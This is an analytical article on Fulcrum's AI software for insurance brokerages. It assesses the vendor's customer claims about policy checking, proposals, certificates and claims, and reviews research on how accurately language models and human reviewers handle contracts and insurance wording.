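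"Without manual intervention" may mean only that nobody has to retype the data. After an employee approves a change, the software writes it into the record. A later article, Risk & Insurance's *How AI Built for Insurance Is Helping Brokerages Work Smarter* (2026), which the magazine's advertising department produced with Fulcrum, is worded more carefully. It says the software works without manual intervention "for every transaction", which could mean that some transactions still need it.

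Some customers might also let certain updates go through automatically. Fulcrum's terms make customers responsible for approving workflow automations and field mappings before launch, so a customer could in principle approve an automation once and let it run. A field mapping determines which extracted value goes into which field of the brokerage's database. But none of the customers above is described as letting updates go through automatically, and Tonelli told Douglas that users still have to tell the system what they want done. At The Buckner Company, an executive says account managers can "click a button, walk away, come back" to a finished check, and they then review the flagged items and push the updates themselves, according to Fulcrum.

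Under Fulcrum's terms, the customer must determine whether the output is accurate and complete, and Fulcrum does not promise that a check will find every error or omission. Customers also must not use the output as the sole basis for a materially adverse insurance decision without appropriate human review.

Updating the record can interfere with asking the carrier for a correction. In the contractor's case, the brokerage should ask the carrier to restore the $2,000,000 limit. If an employee first pushes the policy's $1,000,000 limit into the database, the record will show the coverage in force, as a certificate should. But the push may also overwrite the limit the brokerage ordered. If it does, the next comparison with that record will find no discrepancy, and the brokerage could miss the correction unless someone has already sent the request to the carrier or set a reminder.

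Fulcrum drafts the message when Sebastiani flags a problem for the underwriter, the carrier's employee who decides on coverage. Someone at the brokerage still has to judge whether the request is justified and follow up, and the carrier can refuse.

How closely reviewers check the software's work is unclear. Higginbotham pushed 188,391 updates in 60 days, but Fulcrum does not say whether employees approved them singly or in batches. Reviewing a list is faster than reading a policy because the reviewer skips everything not on the list. A brokerage would have to check some policies in full by hand and compare the results to learn what the software misses. Fulcrum does not mention any such check in its customer reports.

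### Coverage comparisons and proposals

A coverage comparison uses many of the same steps as a policy check, but the documents are supposed to differ. The software puts several carriers' quotes, or an old and a new policy, side by side so that the client can choose. Fulcrum's product page *Proposal generation* says the software standardises the formats, highlights the main differences and produces a result that brokers can use directly with clients.

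Standardising quotes makes them easier to read but can also make them misleading. Deans & Homer give the example of one proposal that advertises $50,000 of coverage for water backup and another that barely mentions it. The first would look better in a table, even though the second may have broader coverage in its main form while the first depends on a limited endorsement.

Fulcrum also offers coverage gap analysis, which compares a policy with the client's requirements and industry benchmarks. Buckner uses its own internal standards for this, and at Heffernan, industry specialists can set standards that apply whenever an account manager runs a review. This makes a specialist's knowledge available across the firm, but an error in a standard would also affect every review that uses it. If the standard for contractors omitted coverage for completed work, for example, every contractor's policy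 could pass without it.

Proposals were the first Fulcrum product that Heffernan's team adopted. Sebastiani builds them from the carrier's quote instead of the agency management system, which may still contain last year's details. Crest's proposals also draw on earlier policies and client requirements. The software extracts the terms and puts them into the brokerage's format. According to Fulcrum, M3 worked with the company to redesign the layout and coverage language of its proposals.

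Each source can introduce an error. The software might use a quote that the carrier has since revised, or carry over a term from the old policy that is not in the new quote. Standard coverage language can describe broader coverage than the carrier's form provides. The software could also leave out a condition, as the agent did with the protective safeguards endorsement. A later check of the policy against the quote may not find any of these mistakes.

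### Certificates

A certificate mostly repeats facts from the policy, so the hard part is choosing the right facts for the right recipient. In the process published by ReSource Pro (2025), its staff verify the request, check the client's master template, confirm the recipient's details and the wording the contract requires, generate the certificate, and check it again before issuing it.

Fulcrum's Certificate Studio appears to do much of the same work. Staff can use it to generate certificates and to review and resolve those the software flags. Fulcrum does not explain why the software flags a certificate or whether unflagged certificates are sent without staff review.

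In the contractor's case, the building owner asks for a certificate showing that it is an additional insured for completed work. The construction contract requires this coverage, and the quote included it. If the brokerage's record still reflects the quote, the software could produce a certificate for coverage that the policy lacks. Only checking the certificate against the policy would catch this error, because the record contains it too.

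The owner may have trouble getting the carrier to honor such a certificate. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the outcome can depend on whether the broker had authority to bind the carrier, whether the carrier received a copy, and whether the broker knowingly misrepresented the coverage.

### Claim analysis

"Claim analysis" is the vaguest item in Fulcrum's announcement. Carriers decide whether to pay claims, but a broker can report a claim, explain the policy to the client and argue the client's case. Software can help with each of these tasks.

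Of the related features, Fulcrum describes the one for loss runs most fully. Staff upload the reports, and the software puts them into a common format, cleans the data and summarises it for renewals and discussions with underwriters. A typical summary would show the number of claims and the amounts paid by year. It could easily count a claim twice when the claim appears in two reports issued months apart. It could also add the amount paid to a total that already includes it. Either mistake would make the client look riskier than it is and might raise the price of its insurance.

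Fulcrum's homepage also lists workflows called "Claims Reporting Requirements" and "Challenge Claims Denial", without describing them. Presumably the first finds the policy's rules for notifying the carrier and the second drafts an argument against a refusal to pay. Tonelli told Risk & Insurance that brokerages use the tools to "analyze a claim scenario". The September 2025 job advertisement listed "claim triage", or sorting claims by urgency or type, as another possible new module, so the claims features are probably newer than policy checking.

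Deciding whether a policy covers a claim is harder than checking whether two documents differ. The law firm McGuireWoods argues in *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026) that a proper answer requires the full policy with every endorsement, the applicable law, the facts of the claim and the principles courts use to interpret policies. A law firm has an interest in clients consulting lawyers, but the contractor's exclusion shows why the point is reasonable. If a pipe bursts during an apartment renovation, coverage may depend on what "residential building" means in that policy and how the state's courts read exclusions.

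The firm worries most about a wrong answer of "no coverage", because the policyholder may never file the claim and the error could go unnoticed. If a broker wrongly tells a client that a loss is covered, the carrier's refusal will at least expose the error.

Claim files also contain more sensitive information than most policies. Under Fulcrum's terms, customers need its written approval to submit protected health information or government identification numbers, so a brokerage might need permission before uploading an injured worker's claim file.

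## What customers report after using Fulcrum

Fulcrum has published reports on several brokerages that use its software. The most detailed results for policy checking come from Heffernan Insurance Brokers, which has about 670 employees, and Higginbotham, which has 140 offices across the United States. Fulcrum chose which customers to write about and does not explain how the results were measured.

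### Heffernan's faster checks

Heffernan started with Fulcrum's proposal software in 2024 and then turned to policy checking. A check that used to take up to 15 days now takes minutes, according to Fulcrum, and the brokerage has earned a threefold return on its investment.

Fulcrum has published at least three versions of this case, with different numbers. In the summer of 2025, it wrote that its agent handled 80 per cent of Heffernan's policy checks, or "tens of thousands annually". Another version has the same percentage but only "thousands yearly". The current version omits the percentage and displays "100% Adoption" above a story about policy checking, although in the text that figure refers to proposals. The summer 2025 version also gives two times per check, an average of 15 minutes at the top and 5 to 10 minutes further down. The shorter time could be the software's part and the longer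 one the whole check, but Fulcrum does not say so.

Heffernan's own account is more cautious. Heffernan Insurance Brokers (2025) wrote in September, in *How Heffernan Transformed the Policy Checking Status Quo*, that it was "now transitioning" 80 per cent of its checks to Fulcrum. So the move was still under way weeks after Fulcrum had presented it as finished, and the annual totals were probably projections. Heffernan limited the 15-minute figure to standard policies and did not mention a threefold return. It described the old turnaround as "up to multiple days", which is vaguer than Fulcrum's 15 days. But Sebastiani, the Heffernan account manager in the sponsored Insurance Journal article, remembers outsourced checks taking two weeks and sometimes longer, so at least one team did wait that long.

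### Waiting time and working time

Most of the 15-day turnaround was waiting. Sebastiani describes a 14-day wait for the outsourcing firm's list of discrepancies, followed by an hour of updating Applied Epic by hand. Lexie Tonelli of Fulcrum told Risk & Insurance that the check used to involve more than two weeks of waiting plus an hour of review, and now takes 15 minutes in all. On those figures, the client can get the policy about two weeks sooner, and the account manager saves about 45 minutes. The brokerage also stops paying the outsourcing firm for the check.

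Insurance Journal's *Scaling Account Teams Without Hiring* (2026), also sponsored by Fulcrum, concedes that account managers rarely spend the two weeks on the check itself. It sits in a queue while they work on renewals, certificates and client requests. The article's author helped a large brokerage absorb more than 25 acquired agencies.

Fulcrum reports that turnaround for policy checks at Crest Insurance Group fell from 30 days to under 30 minutes, which is more than 1,440 times as fast. The speedup is so large mainly because the old process consisted mostly of waiting. The number of checks each month rose by 70 per cent. It couldn't have risen as much as the speed did, because Crest doesn't sell enough policies.

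Some comparisons of proposals mix waiting time with working time. Sebastiani used to get a proposal back from a vendor in 24 hours and now builds one in about 10 minutes, but the vendor's staff did not spend all 24 hours working on it. The figures from M3 and Heffernan measure working time only. A manager at M3 told Fulcrum that a new client's proposal used to take a full business day, including overtime, and now takes about an hour. One Heffernan division cut the time for each certificate from between five and eight minutes to one or two, according to a testimonial published by Fulcrum. The saving per certificate is small, but a brokerage may issue thousands of them.

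Faster checking also leaves some of the delay in place. ReSource Pro's *What's Missing in Most Policy Checking Solutions?* (2022) attributes the largest backlogs to account managers' review of the findings, not to the checking. ReSource Pro was selling a tool for that review, but the argument also applies to Fulcrum, whose customers' staff still review what the software flags.

### What a threefold return could mean

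Fulcrum does not publish the costs or benefits behind Heffernan's return, which depends heavily on the number of checks. If Heffernan runs 20,000 checks a year and saves 45 minutes on each, it saves 15,000 hours, about the annual work of seven full-time employees. With 5,000 checks, it saves the work of about two. Both check counts fit one of Fulcrum's descriptions of the volume.

Only part of that saving is cash. Heffernan attributes its return to lower spending on resources and to efficiency gains inside the firm. The outsourcing fees it no longer pays are a direct cash saving, but freeing up an account manager's time benefits the brokerage financially only if it takes on more business or avoids hiring someone.

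In a testimonial on Fulcrum's homepage, Mike Manis, who leads the West region of the insurance broker Lockton, reports an average return of 5 to 1 on the license fee, and closer to 15 to 1 for the heaviest users. Such an average can include many people who hardly use the software. If every license costs the same and a fifth of users get 15 to 1, the rest average only 2.5 to 1. That is still a good return, but it doesn't account for the time staff spend on training and testing.

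### Higginbotham's 367 policies a day

Before buying Fulcrum's software, Higginbotham split policy checking between a dedicated team and client-facing employees, who followed their own methods. Fulcrum reports that the brokerage went from checking 33 policies a day to 367. Higginbotham pushed 188,391 updates into its agency management system in 60 days, and 1,200 people now use the software.

The increase from 33 to 367 policies a day is about elevenfold, which Fulcrum calls "10x faster". The figures measure volume, not speed, and volume depends partly on how many people do the work. Fulcrum does not give the size of the checking team before or after. The figure of 33 may also leave out policies that client-facing employees checked themselves, which would make the increase look larger than it was. Fulcrum separately claims a fifteenfold increase in capacity. That would be about 495 policies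 a day, perhaps the number the team could handle if more arrived.

Neither rate would let the team check every policy in a year, before renewals start the cycle again. Higginbotham had 225,000 policies, according to Bettie Baggette, its executive vice president. At 367 each working day, the team would check about 92,000 a year, or 41 per cent. At 495 a day, it would check 55 per cent. Checking them all every year would take 900 a day, yet Fulcrum writes that the team now has the capacity to cover "the entire book of business".

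The most likely explanation is that many of the 225,000 policies don't need this kind of check. Higginbotham also sells personal insurance and employee benefits, and Baggette was describing policies across the whole firm. If only about 92,000 were commercial policies that the team had to check, the claim would hold. Alternatively, 367 may have been an average from the first weeks, before every office had joined, and the rate may have risen since. The "entire book" might also mean only the business assigned to the checking team. Even if none of these explanations is right, the change is large. At 33 a day, the old process would have covered about 8,000 policies a year, less than 4 per cent of the total.

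The 188,391 updates average about 12 per policy if the team checked 367 policies on each working day of those 60 days, or between eight and nine if Fulcrum meant 60 working days. ReSource Pro found similar numbers, with nine errors in the average policy in its 2022 publication and six to eight discrepancies in *Tune your policy checking process for maximum accuracy and growth* (2024). But an update can fill an empty field or copy in a new premium as well as correct a mistake, so the total doesn't show how many clients had the wrong coverage. It does show that Higginbotham's records needed a lot of work and that its staff used the software heavily.

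### The 23 per cent of policies that needed changes

Higginbotham's most useful result is that 23 per cent of the policies it checked required changes from the carrier. At 367 policies a day, that would be about 84 every working day. The rate is far higher than the 5 per cent that some agencies estimated when they spoke to the insurer Utica National, and ReSource Pro's figure of nine errors per policy is higher still. The counts probably differ because some people count harmless mismatches, such as an abbreviated street name, as errors and others don't.

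Higginbotham's checking team reviews the software's findings before asking carriers for changes, so the 23 per cent is presumably not just a count of raw alerts. It suggests that policies often reach the brokerage with something its staff want changed. Some of those policies may contain no carrier error. The 2022 Insurance Journal column explains that surplus lines carriers sometimes intend the narrower coverage. Fulcrum does not report how many of the requested changes the carriers made.

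The 23 per cent figure also combines serious and trivial problems. It includes policies with a misspelled name as well as those with a missing endorsement, though only the missing endorsement might lead the insurer to deny a client's claim.

The figure also doesn't measure how many errors the software missed. Fulcrum would have reported the same 23 per cent whether 30 or 50 of every 100 policies needed changes, but the check would have missed seven in the first case and 27 in the second.

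The share of policies that employees flagged under the old process is also missing. If they too found that 23 per cent needed changes, the software is no better at spotting problems in a given policy, but the brokerage now catches about 84 faulty policies a day, up from about eight. If employees used to find 30 per cent, the software may be missing problems they would have caught, or it may be checking a different mix of policies.

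### The claim of 2,500 hours a day

In its funding announcement, Fulcrum said its software was doing more than 2,500 hours of manual work every day across its customers, which equals about 312 eight-hour workdays. Fulcrum did not explain how it calculated the hours, but it presumably multiplied the number of tasks by the time a person would have needed for each.

The result depends heavily on the assumed time, and Fulcrum could have used several other figures that it and its customers have given. Fulcrum reports that each account manager at The Buckner Company ran at least 21 workflows and saved at least 8.5 hours in the first 30 days, or about 24 minutes per workflow. Fulcrum says in its marketplace listing that a manual policy check takes more than three hours, while Tonelli says the account manager's part of an outsourced check takes one hour.

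| Task and assumed time | Tasks a day needed to reach 2,500 hours |
|---|---|
| Certificate, 5 to 8 minutes | 18,750 to 30,000 |
| Average Buckner workflow, about 24 minutes | About 6,200 |
| Policy check, 1 hour | 2,500 |
| Policy check, 3 hours | About 830 |
| Proposal, 6 to 8 hours | About 310 to 420 |

Higginbotham's 367 daily checks would account for 15 per cent of the 2,500 hours if each took one hour, and 44 per cent if each took three. With many large brokerages as customers, Fulcrum could plausibly reach the total under either assumption. But the total measures work done by the software, and brokerages save less time than that because their staff still review the results. If staff now spend 15 minutes on a task that used to take an hour, 2,500 hours of replaced work frees 1,875 hours. Outsourcing firms also used to do some of the replaced work, so it never took up account managers'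 time.

Buckner's result gives a better idea of what one employee gains, which is 8.5 hours in 30 days, or about two hours a week. The numbers in that report are consistent, since 85 per cent of 110 account managers running 21 workflows each comes to just under the 2,000 workflows that Fulcrum reports for the firm. Fulcrum advertises much larger savings in general, with more than eight hours a week in its marketplace listing and more than 15 on its homepage. Tonelli told Douglas that users get about a day back each week, or 20 per cent of their time. Buckner's savings may have grown since its first month, which included time for learning the software. Still, its figure comes from a named firm over a stated period, unlike Tonelli's general estimate.

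The claims about capacity don't match the hours saved. An account manager who saves 15 hours of a 40-hour week can handle 1.6 times as many clients, assuming each takes the same amount of work. Fulcrum promises five times the capacity on its homepage, which would require saving 32 hours. The marketplace listing includes claims of both double the number of accounts and books of business 10 to 20 per cent larger. An increase of 10 to 20 per cent would require saving roughly four to seven hours a week, which is ambitious by Buckner's standard but believable.

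### How much weight the customers' accounts can bear

Reports chosen by a vendor can show that a customer got a result, but not how common that result is, because disappointed customers are unlikely to appear in them. Fulcrum's chief technology officer told Risk & Insurance in May 2026 that 20 of the top 50 brokers were customers, fewer than the "nearly half" reported in January. Fulcrum has published detailed results for only a few of them.

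Some of these customers also have close ties to Fulcrum. M3 is an investor as well as a customer. Kelly Planeta, who praises the software on Heffernan's behalf, wrote Fulcrum's 2025 posts with Tonelli. The two also presented Insurance Journal's webinar *AI for Account Management*, which included a Fulcrum demonstration. Planeta has seen the software at work and her account may be accurate, but she is not really an independent reviewer.

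Leticia Trevino, whom the same case study quotes as Heffernan's chief operating officer, formerly held that position at Patra, a firm that processes insurance work for others, according to The Org's *Leticia Trevino*. She therefore knows the outsourced alternative from the supplier's side. She now runs Mavrix, a brokerage that grew out of Heffernan's group, and praises Fulcrum's proposals on its homepage. Even a satisfied customer may want to own part of the technology, as Mavrix has meanwhile launched its own AI platform for policy servicing and renewals, built with another developer, according to Coverager's *Mavrix launches AI platform Millie*.

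No independent user review of Fulcrum appears to be public as of early December 2026. Heffernan's own article comes closest, but it shares whole passages with Fulcrum's version. The most critical account is *The Implementation Gap*, by a Fulcrum employee (Lerch, 2026). Lerch writes that the first 90 days at a brokerage look very different from the demonstration, and that results take longer than anyone expected. Installing the software shows that account managers do the same job in different ways and that policy data is stored inconsistently. Lerch presents this as a problem that preparation can solve, as one would expect from someone who helps install the product. Fulcrum advertises that Sihle Insurance Group reached full adoption within two weeks, but Lerch's experience suggests that buyers should not plan on adopting it that quickly.

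Her account also leaves the cause of the gains unclear, because Higginbotham moved scattered checks to a central team when it introduced the software. A common procedure might have helped even with older tools. ReSource Pro reports that an agency using its service cut turnaround from more than 180 days to 60 within two months, but almost any organised process would look impressive compared with one that slow.

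Customers still have good reason to say the gains are real. A brokerage can see that a two-week queue has gone without a controlled study, and executives at several large firms have made that claim on the record. Customers have also bought more. Heffernan started with proposals, then added policy checks and later certificates, and Foundation Risk Partners says it has sometimes added as many as 70 licenses in a week. Firms may keep using disappointing software for a while, but they have less reason to extend it to more teams.

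Customers give less evidence that the checks are more accurate. Planeta says Heffernan has caught many things it would otherwise have missed, but gives no count. Sihle reports "higher confidence" in its policies but no error rate. Crest describes its old offshore reviews as thorough and complains mainly that they arrived late.

Without the software, though, some policies would have gone unchecked. Tonelli doubts that account managers at firms without an outsourcing arrangement were doing the checks, which is consistent with consultants' accounts of neglect in the trade. In its first week at M3, the software went through more than 400 policies that nobody had yet reviewed. Software that misses some errors can still be better than no check, provided staff don't treat a clean result as proof that the policy is right.

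## What controlled tests show about AI on similar documents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of Fulcrum's accuracy, and Fulcrum's customer reports include no error rates. The closest substitute is research on language models doing similar work, such as finding mistakes in contracts, extracting contract terms and applying insurance wording. These studies can show which parts of a policy check are likely to be hard, but not how well Fulcrum's combination of models and checks handles them.

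### Missed errors and false alarms

Researchers score many of these tests on recall (the share of real errors found) and precision (the share of flags that are real).

Suppose a brokerage checks 100 policies with 60 terms each, and 23 of those 6,000 terms are wrong. This matches Higginbotham's 23 per cent correction rate if each faulty policy had one error. Software with 95 per cent recall finds about 22 of the errors and misses one. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 5,977 correct terms, staff receive about 60 false alarms. Only about 27 per cent of all flags then point to real errors, even though the software classified about 99 per cent of the terms correctly.

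| Recall | Correct terms wrongly flagged | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 22 | 1 | 60 | 27% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 22 | 1 | 6 | 79% |
| 65% | 1% | 15 | 8 | 60 | 20% |

The false-flag rate affects the staff's workload more than recall does, because correct terms outnumber wrong ones by about 260 to 1. Recall matters more to clients, but a brokerage is less likely to notice when it is poor. If recall falls from 95 to 65 per cent, missed errors rise from one to eight, but the list of flags shrinks only from 82 items to 75, which would give staff no reason to suspect a problem. False alarms annoy staff every day, so the vendor will hear complaints about them.

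### Finding mistakes in contracts

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report results for *ContractScrub*, a test of the final check lawyers make before a contract is signed. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts with errors such as misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent language, and the models had to find them. The test has 44 contracts and 3,014 items. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 65.4 per cent, about the best result reported, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 51.1. Newer models have since come out and may well do better.

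Chen and colleagues work for Thomson Reuters, which created the test and sells software to lawyers. Their own model scored 56.3 per cent, behind the general-purpose model GPT-5.4, so they had little to gain from publishing the ranking. They built it from an open model that scored 40.9 per cent before they trained it further, largely on professional work. A vendor that fine-tunes its models could see a similar improvement. On this test they compared models only with one another, so the scores don't show how many of the errors a lawyer would have found.

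Policy checking is easier in one important way than finding contradictions within a contract, because the checker can compare the policy with a quote or an old policy. A halved coverage limit should therefore be easier to catch than a misused definition. The test results are more relevant to mistakes within the policy that a comparison with the quote might not reveal, such as an endorsement that amends the wrong section.

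Some older models did badly even with a reference document. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used AI to plant omissions, contradictions and other flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. In one task, they gave models both the original and altered contracts and asked whether there was any discrepancy. On one group of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had recall above 90 per cent but precision of only about 49 per cent. Judging by these scores, about half the cases contained a planted flaw, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. The models are now out of date, but the result is a good reason to distrust a vendor that quotes recall without precision.

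*XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026) tested several models, including a much newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. The models read a scenario and one clause of a Japanese contract, then listed the risks for the client, points to negotiate and a better wording. Each of the 93 clauses came with three to six points that the drafters considered important, taken from official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5 per cent of these points. It also did the grading, so the exact figure is uncertain, and a competent lawyer might reasonably raise points that the commentary omits. The task is harder than spotting that wording has changed, and is closer to deciding whether the contractor's new residential exclusion matters.

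### Extracting the terms

Software has to extract the right values from two documents before it can compare them. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Few Good Clauses*, using 24 public contracts and 26 fields, including the parties, dates, termination rights and contract value. At least two lawyers read each contract, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Five leading general models found 86 to 90 per cent of the lawyers' answers (recall), and 69 to 78 per cent of the models' own answers matched the lawyers' (precision). GPT-5.4 had the highest recall and the lowest precision.

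The models were nearly perfect on the names of the parties but worst on money. On a 0-to-1 measure combining recall and precision, none scored above 0.48 for a contract's annual value or above 0.74 for its signing date. The scoring may partly explain these results, because it did not convert amounts or dates into a common format. Annual contract value may also require arithmetic, whereas an insurance policy normally states its limits and premium outright, so I expect better scores on those.

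Each model read the whole contract once and filled in all 26 fields in a single answer. Fulcrum says its software makes several passes and has a validation stage, which should catch some of these errors. But a policy check needs the right value from two documents. If software extracts 90 per cent of the terms correctly from each, and the errors are independent, it gets both values right for only 81 per cent of the terms. Quotes are shorter than policies, so the real figure is probably higher.

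Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, whose own specialised model slightly outperformed the five. They also describe a 2024 study by the same group, in which language models reviewed contracts at least as accurately as junior lawyers and legal outsourcing firms, in less time and for less money. Fulcrum makes a similar sales pitch against outsourcing firms. But the study used procurement contracts, and insurance checkers who read the same carriers' forms every day may be more accurate than a legal outsourcer seeing a contract for the first time.

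AI models can give a correct value but cite the wrong source. *FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on reconciling accounts across many documents. On one part of the test, 52 per cent of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and pressing the models to cite carefully hardly changed the rate. Fulcrum promises that reviewers can trace every step to its source. If its links were wrong nearly as often, reviewers would waste time on the wrong pages or stop opening the links. Software can reduce the problem by recording the page when it extracts a value, instead of having a model supply the page later.

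### Applying insurance wording

Language models have become good at following complicated exclusions when given the relevant text. For *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote a construction insurance policy, modelled on London market wording, with exceptions to its exceptions. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it does pay for damage the defect causes to other property. It pays for damage done merely to reach the defect only if the project is worth at least £100 million. Even then, it excludes design defects unless the project is worth at least £500 million.

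In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 56 of 58 coverage questions correctly. In April, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each answered all 74 questions in an enlarged set correctly. On 20 harder questions, the two models scored between 18 and 20. Three of the four configurations tested made the same mistake, finding coverage where an earlier condition had ruled it out. A broker who repeated that answer would wrongly tell a client they were covered.

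The lead researcher, who is not a lawyer, wrote the test questions and answers, and no construction-insurance professional validated them. The researchers' company, Aethis, sells a rule-based alternative to language models, so it had no incentive to make the models look good. The researchers gave the models the full wording and the facts of each claim, whereas the software in a policy check has to find both.

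Simpson and colleagues noticed that some errors disappeared between March and April although the models' names had not changed. An update could also make a model worse, so a brokerage that tests its software once cannot assume that the result will still hold six months later.

### Agents working across files and software

Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to daily insurance work in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*. They simulated a fictional carrier's systems with help from qualified underwriters. An AI assistant had to search a database, read the carrier's guidelines and question a simulated underwriter, who gave at most two facts at a time. The 300 tasks included deciding whether the carrier wanted a business as a customer and what limits and deductibles to offer.

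The 13 models, all from 2025, got between 30 and about 90 per cent of the tasks right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Two smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, recommended products that the carrier did not sell in 58 to 66 per cent of the relevant tasks, apparently because they relied on general knowledge of insurance instead of the guidelines. Even the stronger models were inconsistent. Success fell by about 20 per cent when a model had to get the same task right on repeated attempts. A brokerage that runs thousands of checks could therefore get different lists of discrepancies for two identical policies. Dsouza and colleagues give no score for human underwriters.

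Newer models still make mistakes on broader office work. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned real workplace sessions into tasks that involve mixed files and finished documents. On 120 of these tasks, the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1. The best score on APEX-Agents, an earlier test covering banking, consulting and law, was 24 per cent, according to *kw-bench* (2026). The tasks and scoring differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

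The kinds of error are more useful than the totals. In one example from *Parthenon Law* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened all seven documents in a loan file but left a key formula and two caps out of its memo. In another, it read all 11 files but built its summary around the wrong arbitration award. The equivalent errors in an insurance policy check would be opening every endorsement but omitting one from the results, or comparing the new policy with the wrong year's.

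Policy checking should be less prone to these failures than writing a legal memo, because the steps are the same each time and software can require a value for every item on a fixed checklist. However, a checklist won't catch an unusual endorsement that nobody thought to put on it.

### How well people catch the software's mistakes

Brokerages rely on staff to review Fulcrum's findings, but experiments give reason to doubt how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors.

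People caught 82 per cent of the planted errors that were simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were on the screen. In a policy check, the first two kinds of error resemble a mistyped limit or last year's premium, and the third resembles an exclusion whose effect depends on a definition elsewhere.

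People made fewer corrections when they also had to type in the right value, so a brokerage may get less careful reviews if rejecting a finding takes more clicks than accepting it. People who liked AI missed more errors than those who were sceptical of it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

The participants were online workers, not account managers, and they spent less than a minute on most tables. Insurance staff know the subject and have to answer for their mistakes. Accountability seems to affect how far people over-rely on automation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But more than half of the last seven figures in the experiment were wrong. Errors are much rarer in real policies, which makes it hard to stay alert for them.

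Expertise alone does not ensure that reviewers catch errors in AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new layout helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Fulcrum's line-by-line list could have the same effect, so faster reviews are not evidence that reviewers are more accurate.

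All these people could at least see the faulty output, but an account manager who sees only flagged items cannot catch an error the software never flagged. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting, where the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Reviewing the flags in a policy check can remove false alarms, but it cannot raise recall and may lower it. If staff wrongly dismiss a tenth of the 22 real flags in the earlier example, they miss two more errors, and recall for the whole process falls from 95 to about 87 per cent.

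Having a second model check the result may not help much with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, AI judges were poor at noticing what AI-written clinical notes had left out, and five kinds of remedy, including better prompts and repeated votes, did not make them reliable. Policy checking is easier in one respect, because ordinary code can compare the forms listed in the quote with those listed in the policy.

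### A trial that would measure policy checking directly

A brokerage could answer the question by having Fulcrum's agent, an outsourcing firm and experienced account managers check the same policies. Each would need the same file, including the quote, the order to bind, last year's policy and any emails that changed the terms. Comparing the agent's results before and after staff review them would show what the review adds or loses.

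A separate panel of experts would decide which reported discrepancies were real, without knowing who had reported them. That would give the precision of each method. Recall is harder to measure, since all three could miss the same error, so the researchers could plant some errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did so with financial summaries, each of which contained either no error or one wrong figure of a known type, such as a figure from another company or an outdated period. For policies, the planted errors should include wrong limits, a missing endorsement, and an exclusion with new wording under its old form number. The outsourcing firm should not know which policies belong to the trial, or it might take unusual care over them.

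One hundred policies would be too few to measure recall precisely. If they contained 23 errors and the agent found 22, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 99 per cent. With 1,000 policies and 230 errors, the range would narrow to roughly 91 to 97 per cent. The panel should also report recall separately for misspelled names and for errors that could cause a client to lose coverage, because a method that found every typing error but only half the missing endorsements could still have a high average.

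The time required may explain why nobody has published such a trial. Fulcrum says a manual check takes three hours a policy, so an expert would need 3,000 hours to read 1,000 policies once. A brokerage could start smaller by choosing 100 policies at random and having an expert check everything the software did not flag. If the expert found no errors, the brokerage could be fairly confident that the software misses an error in fewer than about 3 per cent of its policies. It would still not know whether the outsourcing firm had done any worse.

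## Liability and court records on missed errors and access to data

An error missed in a policy check may do no harm for years, until the client has a loss, the carrier refuses to pay and the client blames the brokerage. Liability insurers report that such claims are becoming more frequent and more expensive, according to *Five Top Tips to Prevent the Most Frequent Errors & Omissions Claims*, advice from the Big I, the national association of independent insurance agents.

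### Which mistakes a policy check could catch

Utica National, which insures agencies against errors-and-omissions claims, lists six common causes. A policy check would help with some of them.

| Cause of claim | Would a policy check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Failure to place or renew coverage | Yes, if the policy has the wrong terms; usually not if there is no policy |
| Mistake on a certificate | Only if someone compares the certificate with the policy |
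| Failure to obtain or maintain proper coverage | Yes, if the policy omits something the client requested; not if nobody identified the need |
| Inaccurate information or advice | Rarely |
| Failure to warn of a cancellation or replace the coverage | No |
| Failure to report a client's claim to the carrier | No |

The third cause is the most common for agents who sell property and casualty insurance. Utica National says the problem often arises because the agency never properly analysed the client's risks. Big I gives the example of a business owner who discovers after a cyberattack that the policy excludes liability to third parties. If nobody asked for that coverage, the order, the quote and the policy will all match, so comparing them won't reveal the gap. Fulcrum's coverage gap analysis has a better chance of finding it because it compares the policy with a standard for that kind of client.

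Policy checking is more useful at renewal. Utica National warns that an agency can leave a client with a gap by failing to notice and explain a change in coverage, and comparing the new policy with last year's is a good way to find such changes. Big I recommends a thorough review of every new and renewal policy because carriers make mistakes and sometimes add exclusions or vague endorsements. If the carrier won't fix the problem, the agency can still protect itself by explaining the reduced coverage to the client and keeping a record of the explanation. In Big I's view, the agency needs to tell the client what could happen if the client fails to comply with a new clause, not just mention the clause.

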